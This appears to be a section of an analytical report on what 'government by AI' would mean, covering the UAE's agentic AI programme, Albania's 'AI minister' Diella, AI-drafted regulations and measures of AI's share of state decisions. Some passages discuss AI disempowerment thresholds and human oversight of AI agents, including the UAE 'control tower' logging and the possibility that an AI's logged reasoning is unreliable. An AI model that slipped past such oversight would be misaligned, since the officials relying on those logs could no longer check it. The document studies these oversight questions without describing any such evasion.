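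The score only picked people out, and an old, harsh rule determined what they lost. Under the tax authority's reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading for years. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of some 230 families in August 2017, but the court did not abandon the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee wrote in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") that officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had all failed the parents. The cabinet resigned the next month. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

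People were still governing in all these cases. In each country a minister, an agency head or a court had the power to stop the harm, and someone eventually used it, although far too late for many families. The amount of harm a system does is therefore a poor sign of whether AI is governing. A system that set its own standards would come much closer to government by AI, even if it treated everyone kindly.

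### Two hard cases

Suppose a language model decides planning applications alone, under a statute that allows a new house if it is "in keeping with the character of the area". The model reads the plans and the neighbours' letters, refuses a flat roof and gives two pages of sensible reasons. German scholars would exclude this decision from full automation, because planning requires someone to balance interests and often to hear third parties. The pencil test would exclude it too. Two careful officials with the same statute and file might disagree, so the legislature has not fixed the outcome, and the model has to judge for itself what fits the area's character.

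Refusing one application for a roof matters little to a state. But after 5,000 applications, the model's decisions amount to rule-making, even though nobody passed a rule. They have in effect settled what the character of the area is, and therefore whether the town gets flat roofs, tall houses or cheap flats.

The town could return to ordinary digital administration by writing down permitted heights, materials and roof shapes, and using the model only to read the drawings. The model would still make mistakes, but an official could identify them by checking the drawings against the rule. But with a fixed list, the town would refuse some good buildings that a thoughtful official, or a good model, would have allowed. Legislatures often leave a phrase vague for that reason.

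In the other hard case, an agency asks a model to write detailed guidance on what counts as a suitable job for an unemployed person, adopts the text, and then has the model decide claims under it. This passes the pencil test, because anyone can check a decision against the written rule. But a person may not have chosen the rule, so the test also needs to cover who did. We can reuse the question about the café permit and ask whether the agency's head would have signed a quite different draft just as readily. If so, the model made the policy as well as applying it. If she argued with the draft and changed the parts she disagreed with, this is ordinary digital administration, even though the model wrote the first draft.

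Legal scholars have anticipated parts of this. Abiri cites a warning by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron about "rulemaking by model iteration rather than public comment", in which an agency changes its policy by updating its software. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) add that American agencies increasingly use AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, while the legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and court review are still designed for human officials. This can happen especially easily with guidance, because American agencies can usually issue it without first seeking public comment.

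### AI that drafts and prunes regulations

Some governments already use AI to help write the rules themselves. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft new regulations. A presenter told staff Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and the department wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough". The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

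Several people still handle such drafts, and most binding federal rules also go out for public comment, so people formally decide what the rule says. But the plan is meant to speed up the process, and officials who receive many more drafts will have less time for each one unless the department hires more staff to handle them. A plausible but unexamined sentence in a safety regulation could bind an industry for years.

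Removing regulations can take as much judgement as drafting them. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to sort through about 200,000 federal regulations, with the aim of removing half. At the housing department it had produced decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in some of them. A list of provisions that no statute requires is useful, but whether to keep a protection that the law permits without requiring is a political question, and marking such provisions for removal by default is in effect a recommendation to remove them.

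Virginia gave AI a narrower task. In July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin signed an executive order that had AI agents scan the state's regulations and guidance for conflicts with statutes, duplicated requirements and needlessly long wording. State agencies then decide what to change. An official can verify most of these findings by comparing the two texts, so Virginia's plan stays fairly close to ordinary digital administration, at least as long as someone checks the findings.

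The United Arab Emirates has described the most ambitious system. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services in one AI system. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The system is also meant to track how laws affect the population and the economy, and to regularly suggest amendments.

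Ministers would still have to adopt each amendment, but they would face less scrutiny than their American counterparts because the UAE's Federal National Council only advises on legislation. Under the plan, the system would also help choose which laws to change. A prime minister who consults a chatbot still decides what to ask it, but Emirati ministers could end up mostly considering changes that the system had suggested.

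## What "most governmental decisions" means, and the test case of the United Arab Emirates

The Emirati government also wants to move half of its work to AI agents by 2028. Whether that would amount to government by AI depends on which work it moves. Issuing a parking permit and declaring war are both governmental decisions, and if they count equally, AI could make most governmental decisions while people still made all the major ones.

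In a hypothetical state with ten million residents, AI makes all of the government's routine determinations and half of its individual decisions that involve discretion.

| Kind of decision | Example | Total per year | AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine determinations | a pension worked out from a fixed formula | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Discretionary individual decisions | the closing time for a café's tables | 200,000 | 100,000 |
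| Regulations | safety rules for lifts | 2,000 | 0 |
| Statutes | a new planning law | 100 | 0 |
| Highest decisions | the budget, the choice of ministers, war | 10 | 0 |

### Number, money, kind and control over the rules

By number, AI makes 10,100,000 of the 10,202,110 decisions, or 99%, and nearly all of these are routine determinations. If officials took back every discretionary decision, the AI share would fall only to 98%, so a state could score almost as high with software no more advanced than the program behind Universal Credit. If AI instead wrote every regulation and statute and made the ten highest decisions, while clerks did everything else by hand, it would decide on taxes, ministers and wars, but its share would be only 0.02%.

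Counting money gives large decisions more weight, but the same money can be counted under several decisions. If a state spends 100 billion a year, 60 billion of it on pensions and benefits that AI calculates, then AI could be said to decide 60% of the budget, or none of it, since parliament set the rates and a ministry wrote the rules on who qualifies. A better measure would be how much money would have gone elsewhere if the decision-maker had chosen differently. A program that applies a fixed pension formula would have a share of zero, because the formula determines the payments, while a model that awards research grants at its own discretion would account for all the grant money. Working this out for a whole state would take a lot of guesswork, though.

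The number of people affected is an equally unreliable measure. If each individual decision affects one person, and each regulation, statute and highest decision affects all ten million residents, the AI share drops from 99% to 0.05%. Most regulations affect far fewer people, but even at 1,000 people per regulation the share is only about 1%, because the statutes outweigh everything else.

Counting the people affected can create the opposite distortion by overstating AI's role in government. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how American insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny treatment under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance mainly for older people. According to the article, this could be a matter of life and death for about thirty million Americans. By that count, it might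 be one of the world's largest cases of AI making public decisions. But many of the thirty million may never ask for a treatment that an algorithm refuses, and Congress still decides whether the programme exists.

Another approach is to give each kind of decision equal weight. AI makes 100% of the first kind, 50% of the second and none of the other three, which averages 30%. That seems more sensible than 99%, but the figure depends on how someone divides decisions into kinds. If the routine determinations are split into three kinds (taxes, benefits and licences), there are seven kinds and the average rises to 50%, although AI still makes the same decisions.

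Measured by control over the rules, AI's share is zero, because people make all 2,100 regulations and statutes. This measure comes closest to what people usually mean by governing, since one rule can determine many decisions. But zero may understate AI's control, because the standard the model sets for itself in 100,000 discretionary decisions a year can work like an unwritten regulation. The share would also stay at zero if a minister signed 2,000 AI-drafted rules without reading them.

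### What a workable definition must require

A definition should first leave out ordinary digital administration, in which rules written by people already settle the outcome. In the invented state, this removes the ten million routine determinations. AI then makes 100,000 of the remaining 202,110 decisions, or 49%. If it decided another 1,056 café permits, it would make more than half of the decisions without having written any rules.

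A single total is therefore not enough. AI should have to make more than half of the discretionary individual decisions and, counted separately, more than half of the rule-making decisions, including the budget. As with the café permit, it should be the effective decision-maker, whoever signs. The arrangement should also last at least a full budget year, since a month's trial in which people stand ready to step in is more like an experiment than a government.

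The invented state fails narrowly on permits, where AI makes exactly half of the decisions rather than most, and completely on rules. To pass, AI would have to make one more discretionary decision, and it would also have to decide the budget and 1,051 of the 2,100 regulations and statutes.

Even this measure can mislead, because regulations outnumber statutes twenty to one. AI could reach 1,051 by writing rules on parking zones and fishing seasons while parliament still wrote every controversial law. No formula can completely fix this, because someone would have to judge which rules matter, and reasonable people would disagree about some of them.

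The definition need not require AI to make all ten of the highest decisions. If people still chose ministers and decided whether to go to war, but AI set the budget and wrote most of the important laws, AI would be making most governmental decisions. This would be true even if people could dismiss the AI, just as an agency can make rules that bind millions even though parliament could abolish it. But if the people in charge regularly overruled the AI, it wouldn't be the effective decision-maker.

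### Measuring the effect on people

One could look at what AI systems stop people from doing instead of counting decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, drew up thresholds of this kind. For its study *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). It asked them which events would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

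Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts with play money, has a question about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", titled *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The answer is yes if AI systems in at least one country cross any of five thresholds by 2030.

| What AI systems restrict | Smallest share | Shortest time | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|---|
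| Access to money | 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 |
| Voting, in a liberal democracy | 5% of voting-age citizens | one national election | felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
| Travel and movement | more than 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
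| Internet access, in full or in part | more than 10% of the population | 3 months | none |
| Certain housing or work, by law | more than 5% of citizens | 1 year | about 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

Some of these are much further from current practice than others. The No Fly List would have needed to be about 120 times longer to cover 3% of Americans, whereas 800,000 frozen accounts come to about 1.2% of the British population if each belonged to a different person. To count, banks would also have had to keep the accounts frozen for a year, and AI would have had to be responsible for the freezes.

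On average, the eight superforecasters in the study put the chance of a yes by 2030 at 16%, and five experts put it at 37%. These experts were already very worried about AI, and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so neither average represents its profession. For both groups, the question ranked as the most informative of those about 2030. But the superforecasters' ranking came mostly from one person, who would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if the answer were yes. On average, the other seven would hardly have changed their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the ratings.

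The market price on Manifold was 34% in March 2025 and still 34% that December. With so little trading, the price reflects a few people's old guesses more than a considered forecast.

A reader objected under the market that these thresholds are far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment. The phrase suggested to the reader that AI had taken over a whole national government, for example through blackmail, wealth or deadly force. That is a fair criticism of the name, because a country where software wrongly blocks 3% of residents from travelling has a serious problem but still has a government that can probably switch the software off.

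One reply is that the study was looking for "warning shots", early events that would change people's minds about a later catastrophe, so it didn't need an event in which the catastrophe had already happened. The thresholds also cover events that a count of decisions misses. In the invented state, a single AI-written regulation that kept 300,001 people from travelling for three months would cross the threshold, though it would be only one of 2,000 regulations that year.

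But as a test of who governs, the thresholds can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose parliament orders the suspension of driving licences for unpaid fines, and a program suspends 4% of residents' licences for three months. If people count the program as AI, this might qualify as government by AI, even though parliament chose the rule and the program only applied it. Yet an AI system that wrote every law and set every budget, but never kept anyone from money, votes, travel, the internet, housing or work, would cross none of the thresholds. The thresholds could still be useful as a warning of harm.

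### The plan of April 2026

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who also rules Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He also called AI an "executive partner" that would support decisions, the state news agency WAM (2026) reported. He thus promised both AI that makes decisions autonomously and AI that supports them, which are quite different.

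The government also announced that for two years it will assess ministers and directors general partly on how well and how fast they adopt the technology. A director who thinks an agent isn't ready for real cases could therefore damage his own assessment by holding it back.

In May the Cabinet chose the first federal services to convert, in four groups for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Each ministry formed a team under its minister to convert at least half of its services and operations. According to WAM (2026), these teams also set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the change, so the people being assessed help decide what counts as success.

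Two days later the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, presented five tracks to more than 400 senior officials. One is to train all 80,000 federal employees. Three others cover AI technology and data, internal operations such as procurement and audit, and public services. The track on strategy and governance reaches furthest into policy. Its targets are to speed up complex decisions tenfold and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%, WAM (2026) reported. A minister or another senior official leads each track.

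Read literally, the accuracy target can be met only if at most half of the government's complex decisions are right today, because accuracy can't go above 100%. The planners may have meant something else, such as a score for quality. The training target is to give the 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000. If they had to review ten times as much work in the same hours, each item would get a tenth of the time. The agents would probably take over some of the checking, but then fewer decisions would depend on an official's judgement.

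The first agents were far less ambitious. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax agent that helps verify data, a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for service staff, and a technical agent that manages IT services and helps solve faults. Apart from some of the IT work, these are mostly at the lowest degree of machine involvement, where the system informs an official who decides. Al Gergawi compared an agent to an extra team member who carries out assigned tasks.

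The plan grew over the summer. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs set a target of 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions, and the Presidential Court set a target of 75% of its services, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. By September, however, the programme's first phase had mostly consisted of training people and surveying what the government does (WAM, 2026).

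On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. The strategy's target is to keep at least 90% of the agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure, although dependence on foreign suppliers could remain an issue. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant through which people will be able to request federal services in their own words from March 2027. WAM (2026) also reports a target of at least halving the time taken by government operations and strategy development. That is much more modest than the tenfold speed-up announced in May, though the earlier figure was for complex decisions.

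### What the 50% counts

The government has described the 50% in several ways.

| 2026 | Half of what | What it moves to |
|---|---|---|
| April | sectors, services and operations | AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making" |
| May | federal services and operations | "Agentic AI systems and operation models" |
| August | operations, services and tasks | "agentic AI-driven models" |
| November | operations, services and procedures | "models supported by Agentic AI" |

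The August wording comes from Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026), and the others from WAM. "Supported by" is weaker than "autonomous", which may mean that the government has lowered its aim, or may reflect loose drafting or translation. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* reported that two days after the Cabinet approved the strategy, Dubai's crown prince again spoke of transforming half of the government's "sectors, services and processes through Agentic AI".

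None of these versions makes clear what a unit is. The federal government offered 1,633 digital services in the year to September 2026 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). If the ministries converted half of the services, about 817, agents might handle nearly all transactions or hardly any, depending on whether the ministries chose the busiest services or the quietest. Many transactions, such as paying a fee or downloading a certificate, aren't decisions.

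The government also hasn't defined when a service counts as having moved to agentic AI. An agent that helps an applicant fill in a form could count the same as one that grants the licence. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, as saying that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, especially simple ones with many users. He thought trust, governance and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. By his reading, the UAE could meet its target in 2028 with officials still making every decision that calls for judgement.

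Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, has given the clearest account of the limits. In October he said that about 70% of services have some tolerance for AI, while in the other 30% the risk of a mistake is too high, so the government isn't considering them for now. He said this was why it chose 50%. But the survey of services that WAM reported in September was part of the programme's first phase, which came months after the prime minister had announced the 50% figure. The government may have done an earlier survey, or it may have chosen the figure before surveying the services.

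Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reported that Al Olama also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect someone's livelihood. Taken literally, this would exclude many decisions, including those on work permits, trade licences and residence visas, because each can determine whether a person earns a living in the UAE. Much of what remained would be like document renewals, which he gave as a lower-risk example and where a fixed rule usually determines the outcome. The government could then reach 50% mostly through ordinary digital administration, with agents replacing older programs. If the government reads "livelihood" narrowly, agents could decide many cases that matter a lot to the people concerned.

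In the same remarks, Al Olama said that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower", which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and AI systems can audit them continuously. An official's statement at a public meeting is good evidence of what the government intends, but weaker evidence that the tower works well. The logged reasoning may also be unreliable.

People could in principle do much of the auditing. If agents handled half of the 308 million transactions and a person spent two minutes on each log, the work would take roughly 2,900 full-time staff out of 80,000. But that would use up some of the savings the programme is supposed to bring, and the government will more likely have people check a sample. What they find would depend partly on whether two minutes is enough to tell a bad decision from a good one.

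Outside assessments are scarce, and most of what the public knows comes from WAM or from Emirati newspapers that repeat it. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the country has the computing infrastructure but that redesigning workflows and policies will take several years. He wants the government to specify which decisions AI may make alone, which need human review and which must be led by people. That would clarify the programme more than another percentage would. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* raises similar worries about accountability and human oversight, and mentions Abu Dhabi's plan for a fully "AI-native" government by 2027. The emirate has its own executive and considerable powers, so it would count as an autonomous region, and the definition could apply there separately.

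### Thirty-two advisors to the Cabinet

Even if agents ran every federal service, people could still make all the rules. The rulers of the seven emirates, meeting as the Federal Supreme Council, elect the president, set the federation's general policy and ratify its laws. The Cabinet proposes those laws and issues regulations. WAM's reports on the programme describe no transfer of these powers to AI. The AI share, measured by control over the rules, is therefore formally zero, as in the invented state.

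AI has nevertheless come closer to the UAE Cabinet than to the cabinets of most other governments. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An advisory member can advise but not vote. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisors, which may be how the government is carrying out that promise.

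The advisors analyse each proposal before the Cabinet, estimate its financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and compare it with practice abroad and national priorities. They also link it to earlier Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation, according to The National. The system then tracks how ministries carry out the decision. This is the second degree in the café permit example, in which the system recommends and a person approves.

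Thirty-two advisors may give less varied advice than one would expect from so many. If they run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, and they all draw on a set of inputs and sources that someone has approved. Whoever approves them has some of the power of a prime minister choosing what to ask a chatbot.

At the same meeting the Cabinet approved what WAM calls a "system to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by agentic AI and the new Advisor, to keep work going and make decisions quickly. The system could draft the text after ministers have agreed on a decision and send it to the right departments. It could also prepare whole decisions between meetings for ministers to approve with a click. The phrase "within a governed framework" fits both readings, but ministers would decide much less under the second.

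A week later, the state news agency WAM quoted two Emirati experts who were confident that ministers would stay in charge. In *Emirati experts* (2026), Mohammed Alketbi said that AI would increasingly help to implement decisions and monitor their results without replacing ministerial judgement. Sultan AlRaeesi called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as AI moves closer to policymaking. Both belong to a national programme for training experts, so they aren't independent. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the vice president who oversees the project, has said more strongly that the new system should use agentic AI "to shape policies and decisions".

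Ministers could test whether they still make the decisions. On one proposal in ten, chosen at random, the Advisor could withhold its recommendation until the ministers had written down their own view. If their views often differed from the recommendation and they often kept them after seeing it, the Advisor would only be informing the Cabinet. If they nearly always switched to the recommendation, the Advisor would be deciding much more than its title suggests, although ministers might sometimes have good reasons to switch.

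The test would matter more as AI takes over the work that comes before a Cabinet meeting. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants its converted operations to spend less time on policies and legislation. A minister could eventually receive a bill, an assessment and a decision ready for signature, all prepared by AI. The Cabinet would still be governing if ministers regularly sent such bills back for reasons of their own, and it could publish how often they did.

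## AI ministers, candidates and leaders

An office is a legal position that gives its holder duties and powers, but the holder doesn't always make the decisions. A constitutional monarch appoints the prime minister after voters and parties have settled who it will be, and an adviser with no office can run a ministry if the minister always takes the advice. So when a government names an AI system as a minister, we still have to find out whether it is the effective decision-maker in anything.

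An AI system can have a title and power, only one of them, or neither. Albania's Diella had neither when it was a help assistant on a government website. Since September 2025 it has had the title of minister, but no one has identified any power that it holds. It would have had both if the Albanian government had carried out its original promise, but no AI system anywhere is known to have both. The Emirati Cabinet's AI Advisor, which can recommend but not vote, is closer to Diella than to a real minister, although its advice may carry some weight.

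AI systems with some power but no official title are easier to find. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance so that residents would not have to pay for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The draft contained ideas he hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. ChatGPT's influence was small, because Rosário chose the purpose and could have deleted the deadline, but it did shape a binding rule. Nobody has shown that Diella has done as much.

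### From website assistant to minister

Diella started work on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for public services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital stamp, according to a government web page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. If the stamped documents were mostly certificates and extracts from registers, as is usual on such portals, Diella had nothing to decide, and this was ordinary digital administration with a human-like interface.

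Edi Rama, the prime minister, promoted it that September after winning a fourth term. He told a meeting of his Socialist Party that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free", according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Besides comparing prices, whoever awards a tender has to judge whether a low bidder can do the work and whether the specification seems written to favour one company. Giving Diella those judgments for every ministry would have been a large transfer of power, because it would have decided who received a good part of the state's money.

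President Bajram Begaj's two decrees, however, gave Diella no powers. The first, on 12 September, appointed Rama, and the second, on 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet. Both made Rama, as prime minister, responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) recounts.

Parliament approved the government on 18 September, in a session where a recorded speech by the avatar played on two large screens. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own, and the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for its decisions. This fits poorly with the decrees, which do name the prime minister as responsible. But responsibility for running the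 system may not include responsibility for each contract it awards, and the decrees left that unclear.

### What Diella has decided

No public record shows that Diella has decided a tender. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that the system had become an autonomous decision-maker. A year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". El País reported that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The system is therefore unlikely to have awarded any contracts by then.

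A secret role is possible in principle, since an official could paste bids into a chatbot without telling anyone. But the government would have strong reason to advertise any tender that Diella decided, and it hasn't advertised one.

The promise has meanwhile become more modest. By August 2026 the plan was for Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, has said she aims to bring AI into procurement by "autumn of next year". MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's media agency, lists the purposes of using AI in procurement as automation, lower costs and more transparency, none of which requires an AI system to choose the winning bidder.

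In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, partly through a video message from the avatar. Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". He added that anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

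Checks by losing bidders could be useful because these bidders know their own bids well and, with money at stake, have more reason to look for errors than an official with 72 seconds per file. They would mostly check their own tenders, though, and a bidder who expects to win the next contract may prefer not to complain. Someone would also need the power to reverse the award.

### The agency and the actor

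Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have accused the director and other senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, of rigging tenders. They say the officials steered contracts worth tens of millions of euros to a criminal group in return for bribes. When the prosecutors announced the case on 16 December 2025, two senior officials were already facing house arrest, Tirana Times reported. According to El País, the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash, and suspended a deputy police chief in Tirana on suspicion of protecting the network.

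The courts have yet to judge these accusations, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for the alleged fraud. Tirana Times also describes earlier stories about Diella, spread by a Russian television host and member of parliament among others, which are separate from the real investigation.

But even if a machine can't take bribes, corruption is still possible in this case, because the people who build a procurement system choose its data, its scoring criteria and who may change them. A corrupt official with the power to change the criteria could add one that only one company meets, and the result would look more impartial than an ordinary rigged tender. The risk would be smaller if an independent body controlled the criteria and outsiders could test the system with invented bids.

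In a separate dispute, Anila Bisha, the Albanian actor who lent her likeness to the assistant that became Diella, has sued over its use. She says she agreed to represent a service on e-Albania, not a member of the government. If she won, the government could quickly give Diella a new face and voice without reassigning any decisions. Replacing a human minister is harder because the powers of the office belong to that person until a successor takes over.

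### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure by decree, which only parliament could do, and had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law (NOA, *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare*, 2025). The court sent the case to a plenary session in November 2025 and considered it in May 2026. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request, so the decrees remain in force.

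The court published its reasons on 9 November, and most of them concern whether it could hear the case. Albania's constitution lists the kinds of dispute that the court may decide, and the judges tested the request against three of these kinds.

The court can review normative acts, meaning general rules. It held that the passages on Diella were addressed to one named person, the prime minister, and set no general rule. They also could not by themselves create new powers, duties or state bodies.

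The Constitutional Court can also settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. The judges accepted that such a dispute can exist even when the bodies deny it, which seems sensible, because a president and prime minister from the same camp would rarely complain about each other. But the deputies had no standing to bring one, because they were not a party to any such conflict and the decrees had not taken away any of their powers, according to the full statement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

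The remaining possibility was a review of whether an office-holder is eligible, which required the court to decide what Diella is. It found that Diella is an AI program without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers, so the eligibility rules did not apply. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own, according to passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court described it as a tool for processing procurement data faster.

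Because Diella isn't a person, it can't be a minister, and nobody can ask the court to check whether it may be one. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the passages. They held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also held that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image.

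Neither the majority nor the dissenters think that software can exercise a minister's powers, and they disagree more about titles than about AI. The majority concluded that the decrees had created no minister, so there was nothing to annul. The dissenters thought the state should not act as if it had one. The majority's reading of the decrees seems right, but the dissenters have a point about the public, whose prime minister had told them that Diella was a minister and would make decisions.

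A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should not have examined grounds the deputies hadn't raised, because the finding that the passages were not general rules was enough to reject the request. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports his warning that examining those grounds could block future cases, because courts usually refuse to reopen questions they have decided.

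The majority also set out principles for any public use of AI. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and the body or official to whom the law gave a power always remains responsible for it. Using AI requires a clear and foreseeable legal basis, especially where the results may affect people's rights. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, data protection, cybersecurity and safeguards against discrimination, and must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

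Under these principles, Rama's promise of September 2025 would be unlawful if he meant it literally, because Diella can't take over a decision that the law gives to a contracting authority. But the principles govern only legal power. An official who approved every ranking Diella produced would keep that power and all of the responsibility, while Diella in effect chose the winners. The duty of human oversight should prevent this, but Green's survey of such duties gives little reason to expect it to unless somebody measures how well the oversight works.

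A losing bidder would probably have a much stronger case than the 39 deputies had, because the bidder could challenge a specific decision that harmed it, and an authority would have to give reasons for that decision. Albanian courts may therefore reach the hard question only after the government starts using Diella for the work it announced in 2025.

### Candidates who promised to listen to an AI

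Rama could give Diella a title just by announcing it, but people who wanted an AI system to win power through an election have had to run as candidates themselves.

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city of about 150,000 people in western Tokyo, in April 2018. His posters showed a silver robot with a woman's features, and foreign newspapers reported that a robot was running. Had he won, Matsuda would have been the mayor, with AI advising him. He proposed to have AI analyse petitions, weigh the likely effects of policies and help draw up the budget. He came last of three candidates with 4,013 votes, about 9%. The runner-up received 4,457 and the incumbent 34,603.

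Victor Miller went further in 2024, when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. The city had refused his request for public records because he wanted to stay anonymous. Miller believed the refusal was illegal and that a chatbot would have applied the law correctly. He built one on OpenAI's technology, called it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, and promised that it would make all the mayor's decisions while he signed the papers and attended the meetings. He got 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary and was eliminated.

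If Miller had won and kept his word, VIC would in effect have made all the mayor of Cheyenne's decisions. That is still far less than running the city, because an elected council passes the ordinances and the budget.

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as "AI Steve" in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour and suggest policies. Volunteers, many of them commuters, would then score the proposals, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for any that more than half of the volunteers supported. He received 179 votes, or 0.3%, and finished last. Endacott also chaired Neural Voice, the company behind the software, so the campaign publicised its product too.

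AI Steve's plan gave AI much less power than Miller's did, although it got the most attention for its AI. The software collected and summarised opinions, and people decided on them. The software could have influenced the outcome through its summaries, as a clerk can by writing the minutes, but the scheme was closer to direct democracy than to government by AI.

Denmark's Synthetic Party, which had a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead, never reached the ballot. The artists' collective Computer Lars and the technology foundation MindFuture founded the party in 2022. They trained the chatbot on the programmes of Danish fringe parties since 1970, hoping to represent the roughly one in five Danes who don't vote. The party proposed a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average wage. It needed about 20,000 signatures to take part in that year's parliamentary election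 and collected only a handful. Any seats would have gone to human candidates, and the project makes more sense as a work of art about representation than as an attempt at government by AI.

A Japanese party put an AI system in charge after two election defeats. Shinji Ishimaru, a former small-town mayor who had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded the Path to Rebirth in January 2025. None of its 42 candidates for Tokyo's assembly won a seat that June, nor did any of its ten candidates for the upper house in July. Ishimaru stepped down, and in September Koki Okumura, a doctoral student in his twenties, won the contest to succeed him. Okumura said an AI system would lead the party and he would assist it. The AI was to help decide how to distribute the party's resources, but would not tell members what political positions to take.

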